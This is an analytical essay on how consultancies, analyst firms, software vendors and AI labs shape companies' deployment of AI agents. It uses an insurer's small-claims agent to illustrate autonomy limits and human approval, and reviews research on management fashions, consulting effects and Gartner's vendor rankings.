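# How consultancies, analyst firms and software vendors shape the way organizations deploy AI agents

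## Who advises companies on AI agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using other software, without a person directing each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, reconcile accounts, write code and process claims. Before deploying an agent, a company has to decide how much it may do alone and who checks it. Many companies buy help with these decisions from consultancies, firms that install software, firms that rate it, and the companies that make it.

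### An insurer and its small claims

In July 2025, the German insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia, a system of AI agents that handles small claims for spoiled food, such as the contents of a fridge after a power cut. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven agents share the work on claims under A$500. A planner agent starts the process and a cyber agent handles data security. Others check whether the policy covers the loss, whether the weather matches the claim and whether there are signs of fraud, and another calculates the payout. An audit agent then writes a summary for a member of staff, who decides whether to pay. The claim reaches that person less than five minutes after the customer files it, and the whole process takes between a few hours and a day.

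An insurer starting from nothing has to make five decisions, each with a cautious option and a more permissive one. The sums and job titles here are illustrative.

| Decision | Cautious answer | Freer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions may the agent take? | Read the claim and the policy, recommend a payment | Also pay, refuse and write to the customer |
| Up to what sum? | A$500 a claim, with a daily total | A$5,000 a claim, no daily total |
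| Who approves? | A claims handler, before every payment | Nobody below the limit; handlers check a sample later |
| What does the system log? | Every document, step and reason | The outcome and a short summary |
| Who can stop it? | Any handler on shift | The IT department, on request |

Together, the answers determine the agent's autonomy, meaning how much it may decide and do before a person must approve or can step in. Risk controls are the limits and checks themselves, including restricted permissions, spending caps, logs, approval steps and any way to stop the agent.

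These controls depend on one another. A limit of A$500 a claim does not limit the total. If a fault makes the agent pay 4,000 bad claims of A$250 in the week after a storm, the insurer loses A$1 million even though every payment is within the limit. Only a daily cap, or a handler who notices the fault and can stop the agent, would contain the loss. Approval also depends on the log. In Nemo, the handler who decides on the payment works from a summary that another agent wrote, so a mistake in the summary could go unnoticed unless the handler can also see the documents behind it.

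The third row of the table needs two more terms. A human in the loop must approve an action before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the agent act and can intervene. Companies do not distinguish the two in their own documents. Allianz's account of Nemo uses "human-in-the-loop" in the strict sense, and a manager there states that "payout decisions are never automated". But Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* defines the same phrase as oversight by designated people who monitor the AI and can correct it, which is a human on the loop. It also reports that Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025 fully automatically, with staff handling the cases where the system was uncertain. The pet system reads invoices and compares them with the policy in what looks like a fixed sequence, so it may not count as an agent. A board that is told "there is a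 human in the loop" therefore still does not know whether anyone reviews a claim before it is paid.

Some free guidance covers when a person should approve an agent's actions. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), summarises a government framework that involves limiting the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, defining checkpoints where a person must approve, testing the system, and training users. The checkpoints matter most for irreversible actions, such as payments, the example given by Fintech News Singapore. An insurer that followed this guidance would have a claims handler approve every payout, but would still have to decide the monetary limit, what to log, and who can stop the agent.

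### The advisers and their business models

Strategy consultancies such as McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain tend to get involved first, while the insurer is still deciding whether to use an agent and in which department. The client pays them to advise its senior management. Fees are traditionally based on time. The firm estimates the hours a project needs and charges more if the work overruns, according to City AM's *AI is driving McKinsey’s business model and talent overhaul*. Outcome-based fees, which depend on results such as money saved, are spreading. The Miami Herald puts them at about a quarter of McKinsey's fees worldwide, while City AM's unnamed source puts performance-based fees at roughly a third. BCG's chief executive, Christoph Schweizer, told The Wall Street Journal in 2026 that three quarters of the firm's largest AI projects carry a variable fee, compared with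 "significantly less than a third" of its other work. The insurer's first contact with one of these firms may well be a free publication. BCG's *From Automation to Autonomy* addresses property and casualty insurers, has a chapter on autonomous agents, and calls the "intelligent insurer" "the new competitive reality".

Analyst firms such as Gartner and Forrester sell research on technology markets, largely by subscription, to companies that buy software and companies that sell it. The insurer would turn to one when drawing up a shortlist of products. Nobody has set a spending limit at that point, but the shortlist already narrows the limits the insurer can set later. Consultancies also care about these firms' assessments. Deloitte, for example, advertises its first place in a Gartner ranking of consulting providers.

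Vendors sell the software or the AI model. An insurer's existing claims system usually comes from a vendor, and the agent may be added as a feature of that system. The client pays by licence, by user or by volume of use. Vendors shape the details of a deployment, such as what the product logs, which approval steps it offers and how it behaves by default. Insurers also hear about one another's plans at vendor events. iTnews' *Hollard Insurance pilots AI in claims division* reports on a pilot that Hollard revealed at an event held by Guidewire, which makes insurance software. Suncorp described its plans for claims agents at a conference held by the data company Databricks, according to iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process*. Suncorp's speaker divided a claim into intake, assessment, fulfilment and settlement, and said that agents could take over tasks within each stage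 while the workflow stayed the same.

Systems integrators then connect the agent to the policy records and the payment system. Accenture and Capgemini are among the largest, but some are as small as Corsica Technologies in Indiana, which has about 200 employees. Clients pay by the hour or by the project, or sign a longer managed-services contract under which the integrator runs part of their operations. Integrators influence the first and fourth rows of the table, because an agent can only do what its connections and permissions allow, and can only leave a record where someone has built one. *How Solution Providers Are Putting AI Agents To Work* (Millward, 2026) describes Corsica building both the agents and the "guardrails and governance" around them for clients in human resources, finance and IT. PwC told Millward that its "managed service 2.0", in which it runs client operations with the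 help of agents, is growing fast. If our insurer bought its claims handling that way, the person who approves a payment might work for the adviser.

PwC is better known as an audit firm. Like Deloitte, EY and KPMG, it audits company accounts and has a large advisory arm, which clients pay for separately. These firms also sell strategy and installation, but they claim particular expertise in control, so they help the insurer decide who gives approval, what evidence the log must contain and how to explain both to a regulator. In The Irish Times' *EY revenue rises as AI consulting offsets slowdown in deal work* (2025), EY names AI projects as a key driver of its consulting growth, including work to transform businesses with AI and advice on governance frameworks for it. EY has also announced a demonstration of controls for AI agents and of "execution evidence", built with technology from the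 chipmaker Nvidia.

The newest advisers are the AI laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the underlying models and charge mainly by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. They now also have their own engineers who help customers get agents running, and they can become involved at any of the five decisions. Allianz has an agreement with Anthropic, which eWEEK's *Allianz Allies With Anthropic For AI-Fueled Insurance* describes as an extension of work that already included the Australian food claims. Schweizer says the laboratories moved into deployment because they want to "lock in that deployment capacity" to speed up adoption and sell more tokens. Schweizer is not a neutral source, because BCG works with these laboratories and may lose business to them, but the explanation fits the way they charge.

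These types of adviser overlap a good deal. WTW, a consultancy with a large insurance practice, also sells insurers pricing software. WTW's *The impact of generative AI on insurance analytics* (2026) reviews a survey by the European Union's insurance supervisor and ends with the firm's own "tools, models, and advisory frameworks", which include the software. Many consultancies also have partnerships with vendors and laboratories, so they may have a financial interest beyond the client's fee.

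### How large the business is

The firms are very large, but how much of their revenue comes from AI is hard to determine. Accenture's *Fact Sheet* reports revenue of $74.2 billion for the year to August 2026, about 814,000 staff and more than 9,000 clients. Business Quarter's *Deloitte technology growth slows amid AI shift* (2026) puts Deloitte's revenue at $74.5 billion for the year to May and cites Gartner's estimate that consulting brought in $41.6 billion in 2025. PwC's revenue was $60.2 billion, according to Bramwell's *PwC Global Revenue Exceeds $60 Billion in FY 2026* (2026), and EY's was $57 billion, according to Bramwell's *EY Global Revenue Grows to $57 Billion in FY 2026* (2026). The totals for Deloitte, PwC and EY include audit and tax, which have little to do with agents.

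The best figures for AI alone come from BCG and Accenture. AI services generated 25% of BCG's 2025 revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue* (2026). That is about $3.6 billion of a total of $14.4 billion. BCG (2026) also uses a wider category, "AI- and tech-focused services", which makes up more than 40% of revenue. Accenture reported about $1.1 billion of revenue from "advanced AI" in the quarter to November 2025, about 6% of that quarter's total, according to Asianet Newsable's *Accenture Stock Heads Toward 1-Month Low* (2025). At that rate Accenture would earn $4.4 billion a year, so the two firms together were earning roughly $8 billion a year from AI work around the end of 2025.

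That sum is unreliable because each firm decides for itself what counts as AI work, and the gap between 25% and 6% may reflect different definitions as much as different amounts of business. Accenture's category combined agents with generative AI in general and with AI in physical machines. Constellation Research's *Accenture says advanced AI is so pervasive it won’t break it out* (2025) reports that the company then stopped publishing the category, saying AI had become part of nearly everything it did. According to the same article, half of Accenture's advanced AI projects also required a data project, and whether to count that second project as AI revenue is a matter of judgment. EY (2025) announced 30% growth in AI-related revenue, but a growth rate alone can't be included in the sum.

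Demand for AI advice has not helped every part of these firms. More than 400 clients began their first advanced AI work with Accenture in fiscal 2026, according to *Accenture CEO* (Fairfield, 2026). Yet *Accenture postQ* (Jain and Khandelwal, 2026) had found weak bookings in June, particularly in managed services. Growth in Deloitte's technology division also fell, from 4.7% to 2.5%. Business Quarter attributes this to clients buying AI while also asking whether it can reduce the outside labour they pay for.

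### Why companies buy the help

The most obvious reason companies seek outside help is a shortage of skilled staff. Schweizer speaks of "not nearly enough capacity" to deploy AI at scale, and Corsica's president told Millward that clients often lack the capacity to build agents themselves. Both sell the missing labour, so their statements alone are weak evidence. But a survey by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, which has no such interest, supports their claims. According to GRC Report's *EIOPA Survey Highlights Rapid but Measured Generative AI Adoption*, shortages of skilled staff slow adoption, and most insurers buy finished AI products or build on models that others have trained.

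The risks are also new to the people who must judge them. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) covers 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two thirds use generative AI, but most are at the proof-of-concept stage. Only 84 of the 957 uses they listed involve agents, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance*, so an insurer planning a claims agent in Europe has few peers whose losses it could study. Singapore's regulator warns that agents may take unauthorised or mistaken actions and, Computer Weekly reports, that people tend to over-trust a system that has worked well before. Nearly half of the policyholders surveyed in Insurance Business' *P&C policyholders warm to AI tools, but not to AI decision-makers* expressed distrust of AI that decides on claims, fraud or policy changes.

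Boards are another reason companies turn to consultancies. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said in 2025 that advanced AI had captured the attention of boards faster than any technology in two decades, while the value had been "underwhelming for many". Fortune (2025) reports Sweet's view that this is why clients come to Accenture. This is a sales argument, but the problem it describes is real. The insurer's managers are under pressure to have an agent and must also defend the A$500 limit to directors who can't tell whether it should be A$50 or A$5,000. A consultancy that has seen other insurers' limits can offer a comparison, and the managers can point to its advice if the limit turns out to be wrong.

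Advisers are present at all five decisions, but that doesn't show that they change the outcome. Their influence depends on what would differ in a deployment without them. Some controls would probably exist anyway, since insurers already limit what a junior claims handler may pay out and could apply the same rule to software. According to EIOPA (2026), 49% of the insurers surveyed have their own AI policies, up from a quarter in 2023, and RPC's *Generative AI EU Market Survey* finds little appetite among insurers for letting agents operate freely. Vendors and laboratories supply the products being deployed, so the question for them is narrower. It is what would change if they sold the software with no advice and no preset options. For both questions, the useful comparison is with an insurer that has the same regulator, claims rules and staff shortage, but no adviser. That insurer might choose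 a different sum, drop the handler's approval, or still be processing spoiled-food claims by hand.

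## Why companies follow advice about new technology

How much an adviser changes a company's decisions depends on why the company listens. If an insurer needs to know how AI agents that handle claims go wrong, an adviser who has watched several fail can tell it things it would otherwise learn by losing money. If its managers have already decided what to deploy and mainly want to reassure the board, they would probably do the same thing without the adviser. Researchers were debating which reason is more common long before AI agents existed, and most of their evidence comes from the management techniques and business software of the 1980s and 1990s.

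### Fashions and shared visions

A management fashion is a passing shared belief that a technique is new, efficient and at the forefront of practice. Abrahamson (1996), in *Management Fashion*, traced the demand for fashions to two expectations held by owners, staff and lenders: that managers will use the most efficient methods available, and that those methods will keep improving. It is often unclear which methods are efficient, so managers do well to adopt the ones that people around them already believe in. Progress also requires something new every few years, so no technique can stay at the forefront for long.

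Consultancies, management gurus, business magazines and business schools supply management techniques in four steps. First they create a technique, adopt one that managers have invented, or revive an old one under a new name. Then they select the techniques they think managers will want, work out an argument for each, and spread them through books, articles and talks. The argument has to establish that companies have a performance gap they must close, and that the technique is the most efficient way to close it. Abrahamson notes that support for the second claim ranges from careful research to a handful of success stories. BCG's warning to insurers about a "new competitive reality" points to such a gap.

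Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a meeting in which workers discuss how to improve what they make. Nearly a third of American organizations with more than 500 employees reported adopting quality circles between 1980 and 1982, and one estimate put the share among the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, at 90%. By 1987 more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that had adopted them had given them up. The number of articles about quality circles followed the same curve, falling after 1983 and returning to its old level by 1986. (Gartner's "hype cycle" is a commercial chart of such waves.)

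Abrahamson's theory does not assume that managers are gullible. Competition from abroad and more demanding customers had created a real quality problem, and managers were looking for ways to deal with it. A fashion can therefore spread a technique that works. Some techniques also remain in use after the fashion passes. In *Clashing Fashions and Institutions*, Abrahamson, Chang and colleagues (2015) point out that company churches and company towns disappeared, while employee vacations, which companies adopted in the same period, are now so ordinary that nobody thinks of them as a technique. They propose testing whether fashion or habit dominates by looking at how a technique's risk of disappearing in a given year changes with its age. The risk should rise if fashion dominates, because suppliers need to replace older techniques, and fall if habit does.

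The best-known account for information technology is Swanson and Ramiller's *The Organizing Vision in Information Systems Innovation* (1997). An organizing vision is a shared idea of what a technology is and how organizations should use it. Vendors, consultants, journalists and early users develop it by talking and writing about the technology. The vision has three functions. It helps people interpret the technology, so a claims director who hears "claims agent" has some idea of what it does. It legitimates the technology by giving reasons for adopting it that a board will accept. It also mobilizes resources, as vendors build products, integrators train staff and companies set budgets, expecting others to do the same.

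Swanson and Ramiller argued that the shared vision matters from the start, and that the cautious companies that adopt a technology just after the pioneers rely heavily on it. Earlier researchers had assumed that the first adopters judge a technology on its merits and that only latecomers follow convention. If Swanson and Ramiller are right, a company can absorb much advice without hiring anyone. The insurer without an adviser in the previous section still reads trade magazines and goes to vendors' conferences, so it doesn't show what a company would do without advice.

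*Organizing vision revisited and reimagined for a changing world* (Swanson, Ramiller and Wang, 2025) reviews more than 150 publications that refer to the theory, covering some 46 technologies, but finds that it has had little influence outside the study of information systems. It is easier to show that people shared a vision of a technology than to show that the vision caused anyone to buy it.

Wang (2009), in *Popular Concepts beyond Organizations*, asked what makes a concept popular. The study looked at enterprise resource planning (ERP), a single software system for a company's finance, purchasing, stock and staff records. Wang counted the articles about ERP in each quarter and compared the counts with press attention to business problems and rival concepts. ERP became more popular when the press paid more attention to the problems its promoters were then claiming it would solve. Attention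 to the problem ERP was originally designed for made no difference. Closely related concepts drew attention away from ERP. After ERP's popularity peaked, the link to business problems disappeared.

The amount of talk about ERP depended partly on what else was worrying managers, and not only on the software itself. Popularity can affect purchases because managers have limited attention. Wang mentions the "airline magazine syndrome", in which a chief executive reads about a technology on a flight and demands action on landing. Thomas Davenport, who helped to launch the reengineering fashion of the early 1990s, said that suppliers of such ideas, himself included, "throw this stuff against the wall" and some of it sticks.

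### Copying other companies

A company may also look at what its competitors are doing instead of weighing the argument for a technology. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three pressures that make organizations in the same field so alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom the organization depends. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members train in the same places and carry the same ideas from job to job. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy others when they are uncertain. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* illustrates these pressures with WNET, a public television station in New York that brought in consultants when the government cut its funding. The station faced coercive pressure to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington, as well as the other two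 pressures. DiMaggio and Powell think consulting firms add a pressure of their own, which is plausible because a firm that advises twenty insurers has an interest in reusing its work.

Copying can be perfectly rational, as in what economists call an informational cascade (Wang, 2009). As an invented example, suppose that a claims agent is a bad buy, and that each insurer runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Insurers decide one after another. They start with no view either way, see earlier insurers' decisions but not their trial results, and follow their own trial when the evidence is evenly balanced.

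If the first two insurers both get a misleading result, both buy. The third buys too, even if its own trial gives the correct result, because it can infer two favourable trials from their purchases and has only one unfavourable trial of its own. Every later insurer is in the same position. The chance that the first two results are both misleading is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and the chance that both are correct is 49%. If the first two results differ, the third insurer is in the same position as the first was. The chance that the industry eventually settles on the wrong choice is therefore 9 / (9 + 49), or about 16%.

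An insurer relying only on its own trial would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying others makes sense for each insurer. But a thousand insurers might then adopt the agent because of two misleading trials. An adviser with many clients could prevent this by sharing the results of the trials, as far as confidentiality allows, but would make it worse by reporting only how many insurers have bought the agent. Similarly, an insurer setting a limit on what an agent may pay out would learn much less from hearing that most insurers chose A$500 than from hearing how much those that chose A$5,000 lost.

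### Learning a hard technology

The explanation most favourable to advisers comes from Attewell's *Technology Diffusion and Organizational Learning* (1992), which used surveys and fieldwork to study how American firms took up business computing. Attewell thought that firms usually know about a complex technology well before they can operate it, and that they put off running it themselves until they have the know-how. Most theories of the time held instead that a technology spreads as news of it spreads. In Attewell's account, outside organizations make a business of lowering the knowledge barrier by selling the technology as a service. A company buys the service at first, then brings the technology in-house once its own staff have learned enough.

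This fits the skill shortages that European insurers report and their reliance on AI that others have built. PwC's offer to run client operations with the help of agents looks like the early stage, in which companies buy the technology as a service. Attewell says less about which companies move first. Fichman and Kemerer (1997), in *The Assimilation of Software Process Innovations*, pointed out that if many firms wait for the barriers to fall, one still has to explain why others adopt while the barriers are high.

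A single company could fit all of these explanations in the same year, but they lead to different expectations about how our insurer would arrive at a payment limit for its claims agent and how long it would need help. The entries in this table are inferences from the theories, and nobody has tested them on AI agents.

| Explanation | Where the payment limit comes from | When the need for advice ends |
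|---|---|---|
| Fashion | Whatever currently looks modern; it rises if more autonomy comes into fashion | It doesn't end, but the subject changes |
| Organizing vision | The range that vendors, advisers and users describe as normal | When claims agents are too routine to discuss |
| Imitation | The limit at an insurer that seems successful | When the insurer's own results are clear enough to judge |
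| Knowledge barriers | Failures that the adviser has seen elsewhere | When the insurer's own staff can test and run the agent |

### What companies gain from being in fashion

If companies adopt techniques partly for appearances, those techniques should improve their reputations even where they don't improve their financial results. Staw and Epstein (2000) tested this in *What Bandwagons Bring*, using 100 of the largest American industrial corporations. They searched newspapers and magazines for articles that mentioned a company together with quality programmes, self-managed teams or employee empowerment, the fashionable techniques of the early 1990s. To measure actual practice, they used Easton and Jarrell's interviews with managers, which identified 36 of the 100 companies as having seriously introduced total quality management (TQM).

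Neither measure was associated with better financial results. Staw and Epstein combined returns on assets, equity and sales, and looked at changes over three, four and five years. In a simpler comparison that didn't account for earlier results, companies with a larger share of their press coverage devoted to the techniques did worse the following year.

Companies that had introduced TQM did gain in reputation. *Fortune* magazine asks executives, outside directors and financial analysts to rate companies in industries they know. Between 1991 and 1995, companies with TQM gained about a third of a point on a scale where the average company scored 6.7, after allowing for their size, performance and earlier reputation. Companies that newspapers linked with the techniques also gained in reputation, whether or not they had introduced TQM. Chief executives of companies associated with the techniques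 received higher salaries and bonuses, but not more of the long-term pay that usually depends on meeting targets.

The raters marked the fashionable companies higher for innovation and quality of management, but not for financial soundness, use of assets or long-term investment value, which an analyst can check. Staw and Epstein found no financial gain, but returns for a whole corporation are a blunt measure. They thought that figures for single plants, or for defects and staff turnover, might have shown some benefit.

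The study closest to our subject is Wang's (2010) *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, which covers 109 companies from the Fortune 500 lists of 1994 to 2003 and eight technologies that had a fashionable period, including ERP, e-commerce and data warehouses. The companies had reported their budgeted investments in each technology, so Wang could separate companies that put money into a technology from those that the press merely linked with it.

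Among companies in the news, a 1% increase in articles mentioning both the company and a technology on the rise was associated with a 0.52% higher reputation score the next year and about 0.27% higher pay for the chief executive. Reputation was higher even if the company had not invested in the technology at the time. The company's later financial performance was neither better nor worse. Companies linked with a technology already past its peak gained no reputation.

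Among companies that invested, each $1 million was associated with a rise of 0.66 points in reputation, on a scale from 1 to 10, and about $45,000 more in pay for the chief executive, regardless of how the company performed. The reputation figure can't hold over a large range, because at that rate about $14 million would take a company from the bottom of the scale to the top. Companies that invested more than their peers did worse financially in the following year but better by the third.

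A manager who recommends a fashionable system may be rewarded a year or two before anyone knows whether it works. I think this is the most worrying of Wang's results for AI agents, because it gives managers a reason to announce early.

Companies in both studies chose which techniques to adopt, so some of the link may run the other way. Journalists like to write about companies that people already admire. Staw and Epstein accounted for earlier reputation, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

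The two studies also disagree about the long run, with Wang finding a gain and Staw and Epstein finding none. Wang argues that this is because most of the eight technologies stayed in use after the excitement had passed, whereas many companies dropped quality circles and TQM. A system that holds a company's records is much harder to abandon than a weekly meeting, so the company has time to learn how to use it.

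### What happens after companies hire consultants

None of this measures what consultants do for their clients. Client lists are usually secret, and for a long time there were "a lot of strongly held views, yet hardly any systematic data", as the economist Simon Jäger puts it in Princeton SPIA's *A First Look at the Value of Consultants* (2025). Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) got around this secrecy in *What Does Consulting Do?* by using Belgian value-added tax records. Belgian firms must report how much they sell to each business customer every year, and they face fines for errors. The records for 2002 to 2023 therefore show every Belgian client of the ten largest strategy consultancies and how much each one paid.

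The clients are mostly large firms, with a median of about 90 full-time staff, compared with two or three at firms that never hired one of the ten consultancies. Clients also tend to have high revenue per worker. The most and least profitable firms are more likely to hire consultants than those in the middle, and the same pattern holds for total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs, not only labour). In a year when a firm buys strategy consulting, the median bill is €328,000, or about 1% of payroll. More than 70% of engagements end within a year.

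To estimate the effects, Bijnens and colleagues looked for sudden jumps in spending on consultancies, defined as years in which a firm spent at least €50,000 and at least three times its average over the previous three years. They used each firm's first such jump, which left 296 firms with enough data. The average firm spent about €600,000 in that year, or 3% of its wage bill. They then built a comparison group from firms that had never hired any of the ten consultancies, weighting them so that the group as a whole had moved in parallel with the clients before the jump. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between the two groups after the jump.

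| Outcome | Average change, from the year of hiring to four years later |
|---|---|
| Value added per worker | +3.6% |
| Revenue per worker | +5.8% |
| Average wage | +2.7% |
| Number of employees | About −2.5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| Total revenue | About +1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| Operating profit as a share of revenue | No clear change |
| Workers' share of income | No clear change |

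The Belgian figures give little support to the common criticism that consulting moves money from workers to managers and shareholders. Wages rose, workers kept their share, and the firms used fewer hours of agency labour, although dismissals went up slightly. Some of the wage increase may come from a change in who works at the firms, for instance if a firm keeps its better-paid staff and lets others go.

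The estimated 3.6% productivity gain is uncertain. Its standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 7%. There was also no clear average gain in total factor productivity.

A bigger difficulty is that firms choose when to hire consultants. If a new chief executive arrives with a plan to reorganize the company and hires a consultancy, productivity may rise because of the executive, and the comparison group doesn't account for that change. Researchers normally check for this kind of problem by testing whether the two groups were already on different trends before the hire. They can't do that here because the method makes the earlier trends match. Bijnens and colleagues say their estimates may mix the effect of the advice with the effect of whatever led the firm to seek it.

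Randomized trials avoid this because they assign consultants to firms at random. Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar ran one with 432 Mexican firms, reported in *The impact of consulting services on small and medium enterprises* (2018). After a year, firms with access to consulting had higher returns on assets and higher total factor productivity. Several years later, they had considerably more employees and a larger wage bill. Different firms had improved different practices, and no single practice explained the gains.

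Bijnens and colleagues report that a trial by Bloom and others (2013) raised productivity in Indian manufacturing plants by 17%, and they put the gain in Mexico at about 27%. Both effects are far larger than even the top of the Belgian range, probably because the Indian and Mexican firms had more to learn. In Belgium, too, firms that were smaller and less productive to begin with gained more.

The trials are the best evidence that consultants can teach a company something useful. They are weaker evidence about large companies that choose when to hire a firm like McKinsey. Consultants also had decades of experience with basic factory quality control, which is well understood, whereas nobody has that much experience with AI agents.

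### Why both sets of findings can be true

The fashion studies and the consulting studies mostly measure different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. Staw and Epstein, like Wang, followed companies linked with particular techniques, whether or not a consultant was involved. The Belgian records show payments to consultancies but not what the advice was. Some of those clients may have paid for help with a fashionable system, and others for advice against adopting one.

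The Belgian study also could not have detected the main effect that the American studies reported, which was a gain in reputation and executive pay. Bijnens and colleagues had no data on reputation, and executives of large Belgian firms usually receive their pay through separate management companies, so it doesn't appear in the payroll figures.

Where the studies measured similar outcomes, their results are fairly close. Staw and Epstein found no improvement in returns, and profitability did not clearly improve in Belgium either, perhaps because higher wages absorbed the gains. The companies Wang studied did worse at first and better by the third year. In Belgium, the effect on labour productivity also grew over time, which could reflect the cost of reorganizing or the time needed to learn.

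Consultants can improve a company's results even when managers hire them mainly to win support for a decision they already favor. Bijnens and colleagues surveyed 70 academics and 37 current or former consultants. In that survey, 64% of the academics and 52% of the consultants agreed that consultants mainly help to push through decisions that managers want to make anyway, by reducing resistance and lending legitimacy. Yet 79% of the consultants also agreed that consulting makes firms more productive, so at least about three in ten must have held both views. The sample is small, but the two views are compatible. A reorganization that managers have wanted for years may be a good idea, and the board may approve it only after reading the consultants' report.

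One consultant in the survey described a role somewhere between teaching and legitimation. The consultant wrote that recommendations are often ideas someone on the staff has already had, which the consultant then presents to decision-makers. For example, an insurer's claims handlers probably know which spoiled-food claims only look routine. If an adviser interviews them and the payment limit reflects what they said, the advice has improved the control even though the adviser knew nothing new about AI.

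The evidence supports the modest claim that outside help can raise productivity, especially in firms with a lot to learn. Companies also gain standing from adopting fashionable technology, whether or not it makes them money. Standing is probably a larger part of the appeal for big, well-run companies, which have less to learn from consultants about ordinary management. But even those companies are new to AI agents, so Attewell's explanation may apply to them more than it did to the buyers of TQM.

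### Risk and the quality of controls

All of these studies measure success by returns, productivity, growth, wages or reputation. None measures how much risk a company took on or whether its controls worked. This is a serious gap for decisions about how much autonomy to give AI agents, because a control costs money every year but pays for itself only in the years when something goes wrong.

Suppose that having a handler approve each claim costs our insurer A$200,000 a year, and that without this step there is a 2% chance each year of a fault that costs A$20 million. The expected loss without the step is A$400,000 a year, so the step is worth twice what it costs. If the insurer drops it on an adviser's recommendation, productivity rises at once. There is about a 90% chance (0.98⁵) that the fault won't occur within five years, in which case the advice would look successful to a researcher who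 examined the accounts.

Rare, large losses would be hard to see in the Belgian study, even though a large sample would normally include some firms whose losses pulled down the average. Bijnens and colleagues capped extreme values at the 2.5% level, a common way to stop a few unusual firms from driving the results. A loss that hits one firm in fifty each year is the sort of value this cap shrinks. They also required four years of data after a firm hired consultants, so a firm that collapsed sooner would drop out of the main estimates. In a separate check, they found that clients were more likely to survive, but they warn that this may reflect the kind of firm that hires consultants. The study excluded financial institutions, a category that in national accounts includes insurers.

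Companies may have the same blind spot. Moser (2011) argues in *Evaluating IT Fashion Investments regarding Risk and Return* that organizations fail to weigh risk and return together when they assess fashionable technology, and that waiting too long is also risky because competitors may get ahead. The consultants in the Belgian survey most often named cost reduction as the measure of a project's success, followed by revenue growth and profit margins. An adviser judged by cost reduction has little reason to recommend an approval step that costs A$200,000 a year.

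Researchers can measure the quality of controls, but they need to do more than read what companies publish. Easton and Jarrell, whose data Staw and Epstein used, started with companies whose annual reports, job titles and quality awards suggested they had TQM programmes. They then interviewed a senior manager at each of 176 companies about what the company had actually done, and rejected 53 companies for inadequate effort. A similar study of AI agents would have to find out what a handler sees before approving a payment, how often handlers refuse one, and whether anyone has tried to stop the agent while it was running.

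## How analyst firms define, rank and forecast the market

An insurer that wants an AI agent to handle small claims can't try every product on sale. Analyst firms sell a way to shorten the list of candidates. They name a market, decide which vendors belong in it, rank those vendors and forecast how the technology will develop. Much of what outsiders know about this work comes from Pollock and Williams, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh. In *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, they describe a $6 billion industry of several hundred firms, with Gartner as the clear leader.

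### From a market's name to a dot on a chart

In July 2013, Gartner announced a new ranking of vendors in "network performance monitoring and diagnostics", products that help companies find faults in their computer networks. It sent one of these vendors, NetScout, a definition of the market, the conditions for entry, the scoring criteria, a timetable and a survey. These steps are public because NetScout disliked its ranking and sued, and the Connecticut Supreme Court described them in *NetScout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.* (2020).

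Gartner ranks vendors in a chart called the Magic Quadrant. According to its *FAQ*, the firm draws one for markets that are "established, distinct and viable", and may cover newer ones in a Market Guide instead. To get on the chart, a vendor has to meet conditions on matters like market presence, product features and customer interest. Analysts may mention a vendor that falls short, but they don't compare it with the others. Gartner (2025) has told vendors that one that qualifies can't withdraw over a result it dislikes.

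Analysts score each vendor on 15 weighted criteria. Seven, including product, pricing and customer experience, make up the vendor's "ability to execute". The other eight, including marketing strategy, business model and innovation, make up its "completeness of vision". Vendors that score high on both are leaders, and those that score low on both are niche players. Challengers score high only on execution, and visionaries only on vision.

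The weights can matter as much as the scores. Suppose analysts score vendors from 1 to 3 on just two criteria, product and sales. Vendor A gets 3 for product and 1 for sales, while vendor B gets 2 and 3. If product carries 70% of the weight, A wins by 2.4 to 2.3. If the two criteria carry equal weight, B wins by 2.5 to 2.0 with the same scores.

None of the 15 criteria is specifically about risk controls. An insurer may want to know whether any claims handler can stop the agent, or whether the log records every document the agent read. Such features could affect a vendor's position on the chart only through the product score, which also covers everything else the product does. Gartner's companion report, Critical Capabilities, compares products by use case and is probably a better place to look.

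Gartner deliberately emphasized the vendor over the product. In *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool*, Pollock and Williams trace Gartner's chart back to a 1986 Gartner conference and quote a senior analyst's later explanation. The analyst said that business systems had come to do much the same things and that companies kept them for 15 to 25 years. Buyers were therefore choosing a long-term partner, the analyst argued, and the vendor's vision and ability to execute should make up about half of the decision. Pollock and Williams point out that this replaced the question of how well a system fits a particular buyer with the question of how vendors compare with each other.

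The analyst's argument made sense for ERP but is weaker for AI agents, which still differ widely in how much they can do on their own. An insurer needs to know that its vendor will survive, but knowing this does little to help it predict whether the agent will pay a bad claim.

### How buyers and vendors respond

Gartner advises clients to use a Magic Quadrant to narrow their list of providers, but not to base the decision on it alone. This is sensible, but narrowing the list is already a large part of the decision, since a vendor that drops out at this stage never gets to demonstrate its controls. The buyers Pollock and Williams met joked that the chart might be flawed, but used it anyway. Companies rarely buy large systems, and they can't judge one properly until it is running.

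Vendors work hard to improve their positions on Gartner's chart. One marketing director told Pollock and Williams that answering Gartner's questionnaire took about 50 pages. An executive at another vendor, which they call SoftCo, wrote that it needed to move "North" in execution and "East" in vision. Vendors also adapt when Gartner changes its method. Gartner stopped requiring customer references from vendors in 2021, according to Influencer Relations' *Beyond the Dot* (2026). The Influencer Relations site now advises vendors on how to raise the measure of customer interest that helps them get on the chart.

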